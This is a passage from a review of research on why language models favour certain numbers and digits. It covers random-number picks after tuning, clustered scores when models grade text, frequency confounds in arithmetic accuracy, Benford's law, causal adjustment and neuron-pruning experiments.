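Tuning data is also a corpus with its own statistics. If it contains requests for random numbers, the answers may follow human habits, such as choosing 7 and avoiding multiples of 10. The preference would then still come from a corpus statistic, but one in the tuning data. Ansari suggests that human habits may reach the models this way, but did not test this. Tuning may also teach models to settle on a single best answer, and they may then do so even when a request has none.

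West and Potts provide some evidence about which stage of tuning matters. They compared four tuned versions of Llama 3.1, three of them from the Tulu project. The version closest to uniform was a Tulu model that had learned only from example responses. The others had gone through further training, including preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that raters prefer. All three Tulu versions used the same prompt format, so the format cannot explain their differences. Tulu's tuning data is public, so researchers could count the numbers in it.

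Prompts are a bigger problem when comparing base and tuned models. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, and had them continue the pattern. The tuned models received an instruction in chat format, and in the paired comparison their reply was started for them with the word "Answer". Seeing two different answers may have encouraged the base models to spread their probability more evenly. Giving the tuned models the same two examples would show how much this matters. West and Potts also note that their wording for base models may have differed slightly.

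Ansari's models are open and have at most 8 billion parameters. The pattern also appears in larger models. West and Potts found that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 were further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter ones. Gu and colleagues found strong preferences in Google's much larger Gemini models too, but Google does not publish their base versions, so outside researchers cannot tell what tuning changed.

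Picking a random number also differs from calculating. A request for a random number contains no evidence for any particular answer, so the model's output reflects only its prior for that kind of request. An addition problem does contain such evidence, so a model that returns 17 when a user asks for any number need not lean towards 17 when it adds 8 and 7. None of these experiments tested whether the numbers a model picks most often also appear too often in its wrong answers to addition problems. Post-training can also affect arithmetic in other ways, such as by teaching models to write out their working.

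### When models give scores

Number preferences matter in practice when developers use a language model to grade text, including other models' answers. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked four base models and their tuned versions to rate translations from 0 to 9. For most language pairs, the tuned models' scores clustered around 8, even though human scores were distributed differently for each pair.

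Kurtosis, the measure used for this clustering, is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far away. When Gemma 7B graded translations from English to German, kurtosis rose from 0.27 before tuning to 128 after it. The correlation between the model's scores and human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

That was an extreme case. Across the seven language pairs, the tuned model agreed with people better than its base version did in 24 of 28 comparisons. Sato and colleagues suggest that the base models' scores were more varied partly because these models followed instructions poorly and scored almost at random. An even spread of scores therefore does not prove that a model grades well.

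Tuned models' scores did not cluster this way for translations from Nepali and Sinhala. Sato and colleagues suggest that these languages may be rarer in the tuning data, which would mean the clustering depends on what that data contains. They could not check because the developers had not fully disclosed the data.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, used random-number requests to correct such preferences. They first asked a model for random numbers on the grading scale and recorded the probability P(y) of each score y. On a scale with k possible scores, they then calculated a correction:

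B(y) = ln(1/k) − ln P(y)

When the model graded a text, the researchers multiplied a correction, B(y), by a strength setting and added the result to the model's output score for the rating y before the softmax step. Suppose a model picks 4 half the time on a five-point scale, where an even share would be 20%. B(4) is then ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92. At full strength, this multiplies the weight of 4 by 0.4 before the softmax rescales the probabilities.

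The correction worked best when the random-number request also described the grading task. For judging how similar two sentences are, this version raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72 across five tuned models. Most of that gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. For judging how helpful a response was, the average barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.14.

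The preferences that Asato and colleagues measured also differ from those reported in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, where tuned models almost never chose either end of the range. On the grading scales, Llama leaned towards the highest score, Gemma towards both the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral towards 1. Adding a description of the grading task to the request changed the preferences again, so the "random" numbers a model picks most often may not predict which scores it will overuse.

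## What correlations between corpus counts and model outputs can show

All four explanations of numerical errors are compatible with a model making more mistakes on sums with 863 than on sums with 100. Their predictions differ on which wrong answers the model gives, whether a rare operand causes errors by itself, whether base models behave like tuned ones, and what happens when researchers train a model on altered text.

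| Explanation | Direction of errors | Rare operands | Base and tuned models | Training on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common digits and answers become defaults | Towards digits and answers that are common in text | No extra errors if the sums are equally hard and have the same answer | Base models already have the preference | More 9s in the text lead to more wrong 9s |
| Models learn rare numbers less well | Towards neighbouring numbers or their products, common or not | More errors, even if the sums are equally hard | Base models already make the errors | More examples of a number lead to fewer errors with it |
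| Errors come from faulty procedures and tokenization | Towards the results of a particular fault, such as a missed carry | No extra errors if length, carries and tokens match | Base models already make the errors, unless tuning teaches a new method | No change if only the number frequencies change |
| Preferences come from post-training | Towards the tuned model's favourites, such as 17 | No prediction | Only tuned models have the preference | Changing the tuning data matters, but changing the pretraining text does not |

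Each prediction assumes that only one explanation applies, but several could apply to the same model. Researchers can test the predictions in the first three columns on existing models, but testing those in the last column requires training a new one.

Published results are relevant to some of these predictions. Shao and colleagues found a skew in the first wrong digits, which fits the view that common digits become defaults. Razeghi and colleagues measured accuracy gaps that fit the view that models learn rare numbers less well. The 15 pairs of models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* support the post-training view for random numbers, but not for arithmetic.

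Tuning can reverse the relationship between frequency and behaviour, so a frequency effect in a base model may not carry over to the chat assistant built from it. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) measured how well models' output probabilities matched the numbers in a prompt. When two numbers differed more in frequency, the match tended to be worse for base models and better for tuned models.

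### Small and round numbers are easier

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* lists the distribution of numbers in pretraining text as a structural cause of errors, citing evidence that accuracy correlates with the frequency of the operands. The operands' size and roundness alone could produce a strong correlation like this.

Suppose a hypothetical model multiplies the way people do on paper. It gets each product of two non-zero digits right 90% of the time and makes no other mistakes. Multiplying 100 by 37 takes two digit products (1 × 3 and 1 × 7), so the model is right 0.9², or 81%, of the time. Multiplying 99 by 37 takes four, so it is right 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. The table compares the model's accuracy with Woodin and colleagues' counts from the British National Corpus.

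| Number multiplied by 37 | Occurrences in the corpus | Digit products | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 100,000 | 2 | 81% |
| 100 | 14,819 | 2 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 6,975 | 2 | 81% |
| 99 | 881 | 4 | 66% |
| 101 | 429 | 4 | 66% |
| 999 | 182 | 6 | 53% |
| 1,001 | 54 | 4 | 66% |

The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy is 0.85, although the model has no information about frequency. Size and roundness produce the whole correlation.

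But this imaginary model cannot explain everything Razeghi and colleagues found. They used first operands below 100, and even the hardest of these need only twice as many digit products as the easiest. If the imaginary model's accuracy is x on the easy operands, it is x² on the hard ones, so the gap is at most 25 percentage points. GPT-J's largest gap in multiplication between common and rare first operands was 77.6 points. Either frequency matters, or the difficulty of multiplication rises much more steeply for GPT-J than this example assumes.

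Size also doesn't easily explain why GPT-J does better with 24 than with 23, since both numbers have two non-zero digits. But 24 has many more factors and is the number of hours in a day, so calculations with it may be easier or more familiar.

Language models make more errors on longer numbers. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), accuracy was between 97.7% and 99.6% with two-digit operands and lower with four and six digits. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) used a regression with several factors to estimate that each extra digit in the operands lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 14%. Writing numbers in any of five non-standard formats lowered them by 63% to 90%, so the familiarity of a number's format may matter as well as the familiarity of the number itself.

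Psychologists have the same difficulty explaining why people are slower and less accurate on 9 × 8 than on 2 × 3. The cause is still in dispute, according to *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*. One proposal is that schoolchildren practise large problems less, which makes the answers harder to retrieve from memory.

#### When a new test has larger numbers

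The size of numbers has complicated one well-known result about language models. The GSM-Symbolic paper took 100 school maths problems from an older test, GSM8K, and created 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. It found that 25 models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. When they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

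To measure the size of the numbers in a question, they added up the logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question that mentions 12, 40 and 100 has a γ of 1.08 + 1.60 + 2, or about 4.7. Długosz and colleagues chose this measure because longer numbers take up more tokens and larger numbers are probably rarer in the training data. An effect of γ could therefore come from either the length of the numbers or their rarity. Numbers such as 1,000 and 1,001 could help separate the two, because their logarithms are almost identical but the first is about 130 times as common in the British National Corpus.

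McCoy and colleagues tried to separate the effects of size and frequency in their counting experiments by using regressions that included both. Frequency had a significant effect for both models, whether they were counting letters or words. Size had a significant effect only when they were counting letters. These results favour an effect of frequency, but the regressions, like the comparison of neighbouring numbers, leave out roundness.

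### Correct arithmetic favours the digit 1

Products tend to start with 1, which can skew a model's wrong answers and also confounds comparisons between a model and its corpus. *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (2019) states that as more random numbers from the same continuous distribution are multiplied together, the first digits of the products approach Benford's law, whatever the distribution.

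The base-10 logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the part of that sum after the decimal point determines the product's first digit. *Benford's Law and Continuous Dependent Random Variables* (2011) sketches the proof that this part approaches an even spread between 0 and 1 as the number of factors grows. When the spread is even, the first digits follow Benford's law.

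The law is exact only in the limit, but the products approach it quickly. The table gives the results for numbers spread evenly between 10 and 100.

| Numbers multiplied | Products starting with 1 | Products starting with 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Two | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Three | 30.1% | 4.2% |
| Benford's law | 30.1% | 4.6% |

Products of many numbers often converge to Benford's law, but not always. In *The Modulo 1 Central Limit Theorem and Benford's Law for Products*, Miller and Nigrini constructed a sequence of differently distributed numbers whose products never converge to it.

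A corpus full of correct multiplications would therefore contain more leading 1s than any other leading digit, and so would the output of a model that multiplied perfectly. The two would match closely even if the model had no learned preference for 1. To detect such a preference, researchers have to compare a model's answers with the correct answers to the same questions, not with the corpus.

### Estimating causes without retraining

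Researchers can try to remove a confound by comparing questions that match on it. For the imaginary model, suppose that 80% of common operands but only 20% of rare ones need two digit products, and the rest need four. The model gets 78% of questions right with common operands and 69% with rare ones. This nine-point difference disappears when we compare operands that need the same number of digit products. Accuracy is then 81% for those that need two and 66% for those that need four, whether the operands are common or rare.

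The general formula for this calculation is called back-door adjustment:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here X is the suspected cause, Y is the outcome and Z is the set of confounds. do(X) means setting X to a chosen value instead of observing it. The formula calculates the outcome for each value z of the confounds, then averages the results, weighting each by how common that value is overall.

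*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) used this method to estimate how word counts affect a model's answers to factual questions. It studied models that fill in a blank, as in "Barack Obama was born in ___".

The researchers began by drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from one variable to another only if the first directly influences the second. In their graph, facts about the world determine how often a subject and an object, such as Paris and France, appear together. Those co-occurrences and the available ways of wording a fact determine which sentences the corpus contains. The corpus shapes the model, and the model and the question together determine the answer. A standard algorithm uses the graph to identify which variables the researchers need to adjust for.

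Elazar and colleagues tested three shortcuts that a model might use:

- **Exact match:** the model repeats an answer because the corpus contained that exact sentence.
- **Wording and answer:** the model gives the answer that most often appears with the wording, such as "was born in", whoever the question is about.
- **Subject and answer:** the model gives the answer that most often appears with the subject, whatever the question asks. In the corpus, the place most often mentioned with Obama is Chicago, which is not where he was born.

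To test the subject-and-answer shortcut, the researchers also wrote 194 prompts that kept the type of answer but changed the meaning. One model, for example, completed "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France". For each subject and prompt, they compared the object that appeared most often alongside the subject to the second most frequent one. They also adjusted for co-occurrence counts, grouped into five bands.

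The study covered 32 models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families. The table gives the estimated effect of each shortcut in percentage points, where 0 means no effect and 100 means the model always uses the shortcut.

| Models | Exact match | Wording and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base (average) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
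| Four sizes of ALBERT (range) | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The subject-and-answer shortcut had the largest effect in every model except RoBERTa. The effect also varied greatly with the type of fact. In the 25 copies of BERT, it was close to zero for people's occupations and 57.7 points for products' manufacturers.

As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on models with random weights, which had learned nothing from any corpus. The subject-and-answer effects were all below 0.5 points in size, but some wording-and-answer effects reached about 3.5 points in either direction. The 3.1 points for the smallest ALBERT could therefore be noise.

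#### What has to be true

These estimates are causal only if the researchers measured every variable that affects both the word counts and the model's answers. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. They may have missed how closely people associate two things. For example, Paris and France often appear together because people associate them, and that association might lead a model to answer "France" even if the exact count mattered little. The team did not calculate how strong an unmeasured confound would have to be to overturn the results.

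The graph also has to be correct. Elazar and colleagues drew it from their own expertise, and a graph with different arrows could require different adjustments.

Applying the adjustment method to arithmetic would require measuring at least the size and roundness of the operands, the number of steps and carries, the tokenization, and how often people use each number in calculations. It would also require common and rare numbers that are otherwise alike. Below 100, nearly all the most common numbers are small or round, and there are no rare single-digit numbers to compare them with, a gap that a formula cannot fill. Researchers can avoid this problem by retraining a model on text altered to make a small number rare.

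### How much do simple counts explain?

Michaelov and colleagues found that three simple measures can explain up to 98% of the variation in language models' word probabilities. This seems to conflict with *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that an answer's frequency explains only about 2% of the variation in how models' preferences for correct answers change during training.

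The 98% figure is a peak from early in training. The share then falls sharply. In the larger models it keeps falling until late in training, but even in the largest it never drops below half.

Michaelov and colleagues repeated the analysis with counts from a corpus other than the one a model had learned from, and the results barely changed. This helps researchers who have to estimate frequencies for a model whose corpus is secret. But a good fit cannot show that a model learned from a particular corpus, because another large collection of English text would fit about as well. The same problem affects the match between Mistral's wrong digits and Benford's law.

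*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) gives another sign that word frequency has its strongest influence early in training. It compared how improbable a small Pythia model rated metaphorical words with how novel the metaphors were. The correlation peaked at 0.62 after 268 million tokens of training and fell to 0.46 by 15 billion. The words' rarity in the training data correlated with novelty at 0.63 by itself. A researcher who tested only the early model might have concluded that it recognised new metaphors, when it had mostly learned which words were rare.

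Su and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo multiple-choice questions and measured how much higher it scored the correct answer than the highest-scoring wrong one. They examined how this margin changed between 83 billion and 2,457 billion tokens of training. They estimated the correct answer's frequency by counting two- and three-word sequences that ended in it. The answer's rarity was the strongest predictor of the change in margin, but it explained only about 2% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained.

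The two percentages differ for several reasons:

- **What they explain.** Michaelov and colleagues explained the probability of a word in an ordinary sentence. Su and colleagues explained a change in the difference between two answers. If training makes a model favour both answers equally because both are common, their probabilities rise but the margin stays the same.
- **When they measured it.** The 98% comes from the early peak, while Su and colleagues started at 83 billion tokens, well after it.
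- **What they counted.** Three measures together produced the 98%. The 2% is the separate contribution of answer frequency, and Su and colleagues estimated it from a sample of 25.7 billion tokens, about 1% as many as OLMo had read by the end of the period.

Neither figure measures the share of numerical errors that frequency causes. Michaelov and colleagues predicted probabilities for words that people had written, not for a model's mistakes, and a model can answer two questions correctly while assigning very different probabilities to the two answers.

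### Which tasks follow the corpus

The influence of the corpus may also depend on the task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compared four tasks: trivia questions, exam questions, translation and school maths problems from GSM8K. The study mainly used Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile.

For each task, they first looked for pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its answer. They then used the corpus to estimate how likely the second phrase was, given the first:

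P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the model gave to the answer phrases. A high correlation means the model tends to give higher probabilities to answers that accompany such questions more often in the corpus.

| Task | Correlation with the corpus | As models get larger |
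|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 with three-word phrases | Rises |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (MMLU) | Above 0.25 with three-word phrases | Falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning (MMLU) | Generally weaker | Falls |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | – |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | Not significant | – |

The pattern makes sense for trivia such as birthdays, because no procedure can work out a person's date of birth from their name, so a model has to learn it from its training text. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the people mentioned most often online and 23% of those mentioned least.

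Higher accuracy on material that is common in the training text may not mean that a model is repeating that text. The larger Pythia models translated better from languages for which the Pile contained more matching phrase pairs, but their probabilities did not follow the frequencies of those pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the additional data how to translate, rather than to repeat common translations. Models could likewise learn to calculate better with common numbers, rather than to repeat common answers.

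The maths result is much less informative. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so there were few correct solutions to examine. Wang and colleagues also tested OLMo models and again found no significant correlation, but the standard 7-billion-parameter version solved only about 3% of the problems. The lack of correlation on problems a model cannot solve is weak evidence about how it solves the others.

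The method also matches phrases by meaning, which suits a question about a capital city better than arithmetic, because 23 × 18 does not resemble 414 in meaning. A GSM8K solution consists largely of words, so its phrases could be unrelated to corpus counts even if its digits were biased towards 1. Razeghi and colleagues counted the numbers themselves in the same corpus and found large differences in accuracy on simple multiplication.

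Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts' instructions to contain phrases that were either more or less common in the training text. The standard OLMo answered 36.4% of trivia questions correctly with the more common phrases and 29.8% with the rarer ones. On GSM8K, every model scored slightly higher with the rarer phrases, by at most 1.6 points. The experiment changed only the wording of the instructions, not the numbers in the problems, so it could not test whether rare operands or common digits cause errors.

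## Whether a preference for common digits inside the network causes errors

Researchers can read and change a model's internal values while it answers a question. If a preference for common digits causes errors, it should be visible in those values before a wrong digit appears, and removing it should correct wrong answers. Shao and colleagues tested both predictions on the models that produced too many 1s on their balanced benchmark.

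### Where the preference for 1 appears

A network normally converts its running state into token scores only after the last layer. The logit lens makes the same conversion after every layer, which gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. Shao and colleagues used it to find the layers where the preference for the digit 1 arises.

They began with simple arithmetic, where the first wrong digit marks the point of error. To find more cases, they selected questions on which the model was uncertain, using the entropy of its probabilities for the ten digits:

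H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one digit has all the probability and 3.32 when all ten are equally likely. The researchers give an example threshold of 3.0 at layer 26, which is the entropy when eight digits are equally likely and the other two have no probability.

In these uncertain cases, 1 usually had no advantage in the middle layers and became strongly favoured in the last few. Larger digits rose earlier and more gradually. After layers where 1, 3 and 6 were about equally probable, the probability of 1 grew fastest.

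The late rise of 1 differs from the usual order in which models process text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, a 2025 study of predictions layer by layer, found that early layers promote common tokens as guesses, which later layers replace as they take in more context. If the preference for 1 were left over from such a guess, 1 should lead early on. Both results can be true, because the 2025 study covers the whole vocabulary, while the late rise of 1 appears when digits are compared with each other. The late rise could also come from a faulty calculation, without any default preference for 1, because Nikankin and colleagues found that middle and later layers also produce the results of calculations.

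### Scoring a preference for one digit

The logit lens also works on the output of a single component or neuron. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and sorting the scores gives every token a rank. Shao and colleagues used the ranks of the ten digits to define a digit selectivity score:

selectivity for digit i = (sum of the ten digits' ranks) / (rank of digit i)

Suppose a neuron ranks the digit 1 second and each of the other nine digits 20,000th. Its selectivity for 1 is the sum of all ten ranks divided by the rank of 1, which is 180,002/2, or 90,001. If the other digits instead rank 3rd to 11th, the score is 65/2, or 32.5. When all ten digits have about the same rank, each scores about 10. The researchers preferred this measure to probabilities because comparisons between digits become unreliable when all their probabilities are tiny.

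The score doesn't measure how strongly a neuron acts. Doubling a neuron's activation doubles its effect on every token's score but leaves the ranks unchanged, so a neuron that barely activates can score as high as one that largely determines the output.

Shao and colleagues used the selectivity scores to compare attention with the feed-forward layers. In the middle layers, the digit preferences of the running state correlated strongly with those of the attention output. In the later layers, they correlated much more strongly with those of the feed-forward output and hardly at all with those of attention. Since the preference for 1 appears late, they concluded that it comes mainly from the late feed-forward layers. But those layers also help produce correct digits, so the correlation does not distinguish a preference for 1 from ordinary arithmetic.

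#### A correlation across ten digits

The researchers then scored individual feed-forward neurons for each digit and combined the scores into one profile for the whole model. The profile correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in OLMo 2's corpus. In Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral, the 1,000 neurons most selective for 1 also scored higher than the 1,000 most selective for 7.

The correlation of 0.949 between the neurons' digit preferences and digit frequencies in the corpus is based on only ten data points, one for each digit, although the underlying data cover thousands of neurons and trillions of tokens. Even if the digits were independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.99. They are not independent, because both sets of values fall from small digits to large ones, and any two declining sequences are positively correlated. For the digits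 1 to 9, the frequencies given by Benford's law have a correlation of 0.86 with a straight downward line and 0.997 with the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The result therefore shows that the neurons' preferences decline as digits get larger, but not that the corpus is the reason.

Shao and colleagues do not name the model behind the figure. Their neuron plots cover four models, none of which was trained on OLMo 2's corpus, though other large corpora probably have a similar skew.

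They also report no scores for random directions. The final conversion step might rank 1 above 7 for most inputs, regardless of what a neuron has learned. If random directions produced the same declining profile, the preference would lie in that step rather than in the feed-forward neurons.

### Switching off the neurons that favour 1

To test whether the preference causes errors, Shao and colleagues pruned the 0.01% of feed-forward neurons most selective for the digit 1. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 11,008 feed-forward neurons each, so they pruned about 35. They did this only while the model was producing a digit, and allowed it to output only digits at those points. Restricting the output to digits could change some answers by itself.

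The pruned models wrote fewer 1s on every task, which is good evidence that the neurons raise the share of 1s. To see whether this caused errors, we also need to know how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Shao and colleagues report the first number and the change in accuracy, which together give the second:

broken answers = corrected answers − change in accuracy

For Llama 2 on the function task, pruning corrected 1.36% of all answers but raised accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points, so it must have changed about 1.13% from right to wrong. The table gives both shares for each model and task, as percentages of all questions.

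| Model | Evaluate a function: corrected / broken | Solve an equation: corrected / broken | Find a root: corrected / broken | Continue a sequence: corrected / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.36 / 1.13 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.18 / 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 / 1.06 | 1.94 / 1.75 | 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.49 / 2.27 | 5.05 / 4.37 | 4.96 / 5.76 | 4.73 / 3.39 |
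| Gemma 2 9B | 1.69 / 2.09 | 2.14 / 1.85 | 1.94 / 1.90 | 1.16 / 0.63 |

On average, pruning corrected 1.98% of answers and introduced errors in 1.82%, a gain of 0.16 points. This gain is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different accuracies for the same experiment. For Qwen on equations, accuracy rises by 0.68 points in the main results but falls by 0.39 in the appendix. The appendix figures give an average gain of 0.01 points across all 16 combinations.

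Shao and colleagues were not trying to improve accuracy. They argue that so many corrections are unlikely to be coincidental, and that most of the corrected answers had originally contained a wrong small digit. But when a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, almost any disturbance can change which one it outputs, making some wrong answers right by luck and some right answers wrong.

#### The missing control

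Shao and colleagues report no control test in which they prune other neurons, either random ones or ones that favour another digit, such as 7. If pruning random neurons also corrected about 2% of answers, the corrections would not be evidence that a preference for 1 causes errors.

*GKnow* (2026), which examined neurons linked to gender bias, also switched off random neurons for comparison and found that this had no statistically significant effect. It also notes that setting activations to zero can put a network in a state that never occurred during training, so a change in output may partly reflect that state.

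Shao and colleagues' own figures allow a weaker check, because they repeated the experiment with half as many neurons (0.005% instead of 0.01%). If removing the preference for 1 corrects errors, a larger drop in 1s should generally bring more corrections.

| Neurons pruned | Average drop in the share of 1s | Average share of answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 1.9 points | 1.96% |
| 0.01% | 2.9 points | 1.98% |

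Pruning twice as many neurons removed more 1s but corrected almost no more answers. In individual tasks, too, removing more 1s did not reliably correct more answers. For Mistral on roots, the share of 1s fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, close to the balanced 10%, but the model still got more than 99% of the answers wrong. For Gemma on equations, the share of 1s fell by only 0.06 points, yet 2.14% of answers changed from wrong to right.

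When a model cannot calculate a root, then, its preference for 1 may determine only which wrong answer it gives.

#### Numbers that the model miscopied

The best evidence that the preference sometimes causes errors comes from the examples Shao and colleagues printed. In five of the nine, the model miscopied a number before pruning, writing a 1 in place of another digit. One model changed 14100 to 14110 when rewriting an equation, and another copied 1026 as 1126. After pruning, both copied the number correctly.

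These cases need almost no arithmetic, and the right digit is already in the text. They also match the experiment in which Llama 3.1 named a number starting with 1 instead of the last number in a list. A weak bias towards 1 could plausibly change the output of a copying step that is otherwise nearly right.

Another printed example is less clear. For the equation 366k + 9029 = 14885, the original model answered 161 and the pruned model answered 16, which is correct. But the pruned model also worded its solution differently and wrote out the division 5856/366 before answering. That extra step, rather than the removal of a stray 1 by pruning, may explain the correct answer.

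Shao and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples do not show how common such errors are. Counting all the answers that pruning changed could show this. If the preference for 1 causes the errors, pruning should mostly correct answers in which a 1 had replaced another digit, and mostly break answers that should contain a 1. If pruning only disturbed the network at random, neither pattern would appear.

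### Which link pruning tests

In the abstract, Shao and colleagues describe the pruning results as "causal evidence" that digit bias from pretraining can affect a model's behaviour. In the limitations section, however, they write that they "do not claim a causal relationship" between digit frequencies and biased output. The statements are compatible if they refer to different steps between the training corpus and the error.

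Pruning changes the weights in use but not the corpus, so it can test the link from weights to outputs but not the link from corpus to weights. The causal evidence for the link from weights to outputs is good, because the share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations of model and task. The experiment also gives weak evidence about the link from outputs to errors. The neurons would have the same effect whether their preference for 1 came from digit frequencies, from worked solutions in the tuning data, or from something else. Shao and colleagues' only evidence for the link from corpus to weights is the correlation across ten digits, so the pruning results do not justify the word "pretraining" in the abstract.

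*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes between a control handle, which researchers can use to change a model's behaviour, and a variable that the model itself uses to produce that behaviour. A successful intervention shows only that a control handle exists, so even claims about how weights affect outputs need care.

#### One neuron and the number 17

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 40. It chose 17 in 2% of replies, but in 77% after they switched off a single neuron. They then did the same with each of 100 random neurons whose output weights were of similar size, and none raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.3 percentage points. The digit study lacked this kind of control. However, Huang and Liu's control did not match how strongly each neuron was active.

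Huang and Liu next tested whether the neuron explains the model's ordinary choices. They recorded its activation under one instruction, such as a request for any number, and inserted it while the model was following another, such as a request to choose uniformly. If the neuron accounted for the difference in output between the two instructions, this should have moved the output towards what the model produced under the first. On a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 a complete match, the three Qwen3 models they tested scored 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001. Manipulating the neuron can strongly affect whether the model produces 17, but on average the neuron accounts for almost none of the difference between instructions.

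When Huang and Liu switched off the neuron, the arithmetic, copying and comparison answers they checked stayed correct. In a larger arithmetic test, probabilities changed little on average but more on some questions. A neuron can therefore strongly affect which number a model prefers but have little effect on most questions with one right answer.

They also show that similar changes to the neuron's activation can alter one answer but not another, depending on how close the odds were to begin with. With one wording of a request for a number from 1 to 30, the odds of 7 over 5 as the next digit were about 1.5 to 1 after the model had written a 1. A small change to the activation reduced them to 0.97 to 1, and the answer changed from 17 to 15. With another wording, the odds started at about 56,000 to 1. A slightly larger change reduced them to about 39,000 to 1, and the answer remained 17.

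The two changes multiplied the odds by similar amounts, 0.66 and 0.70. Likewise, a preference for 1 in arithmetic can cause an error only when the calculation alone makes 1 and the correct digit almost equally likely.

### Output biases and frequency neurons

A network might also store frequency in parts that do not single out any digit. One candidate is a bias that the network adds to its running state just before converting that state into token scores. The bias is the same for every input, so it acts like a fixed prior.

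Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found a bias toward common words in BERT and GPT-2. In the smallest GPT-2, the amount this bias adds to each word's score has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. When the researchers removed the bias, the model gave common words less probability and rare words more.

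The table shows the effect in four sizes of GPT-2. Distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its corpus, and is 0 if they match exactly. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower values are better.

| GPT-2 model | Distance with the bias | Distance without it | Perplexity with the bias | Perplexity without it |
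|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

All four models match the corpus frequencies equally well, but only the smaller ones depend heavily on this bias to do so. The larger ones must store most of the frequency information elsewhere.

The finding also fits with Meister and colleagues, who saw that the bias term added to the token scores hardly changed during training. GPT-2 has no such term, while BERT does, but removing it had little effect. The bias term one step earlier had a larger effect.

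Later training can change what the bias encodes. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the bias's correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with word frequency in the original corpus fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73. If a preference for a digit were stored in this bias, both pretraining and fine-tuning could have contributed to it.

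However, this kind of bias cannot explain the excess of 1s in Llama models because, as Stolfo and colleagues note, Llama's final normalisation step has no bias term.

Frequency information could also be in the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in Pythia and GPT-2 models, which shift each token's score according to its frequency. To identify these neurons, they fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the measurement while cancelling any shift of the scores towards or away from common tokens. If the change in loss was smaller the second time, the neuron had been affecting the loss through that shift.

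A small contribution from such a neuron would change the odds between digits only slightly. Suppose it adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to that token's score, and 1 is 6.6 times as common as 9. The score of 1 then rises relative to that of 9 by 0.1 × ln 6.6, or about 0.19, which multiplies the odds of 1 over 9 by about 1.2. That would change the model's choice only if the two digits were already nearly tied. A neuron with the opposite effect would favour 9 by the same factor.

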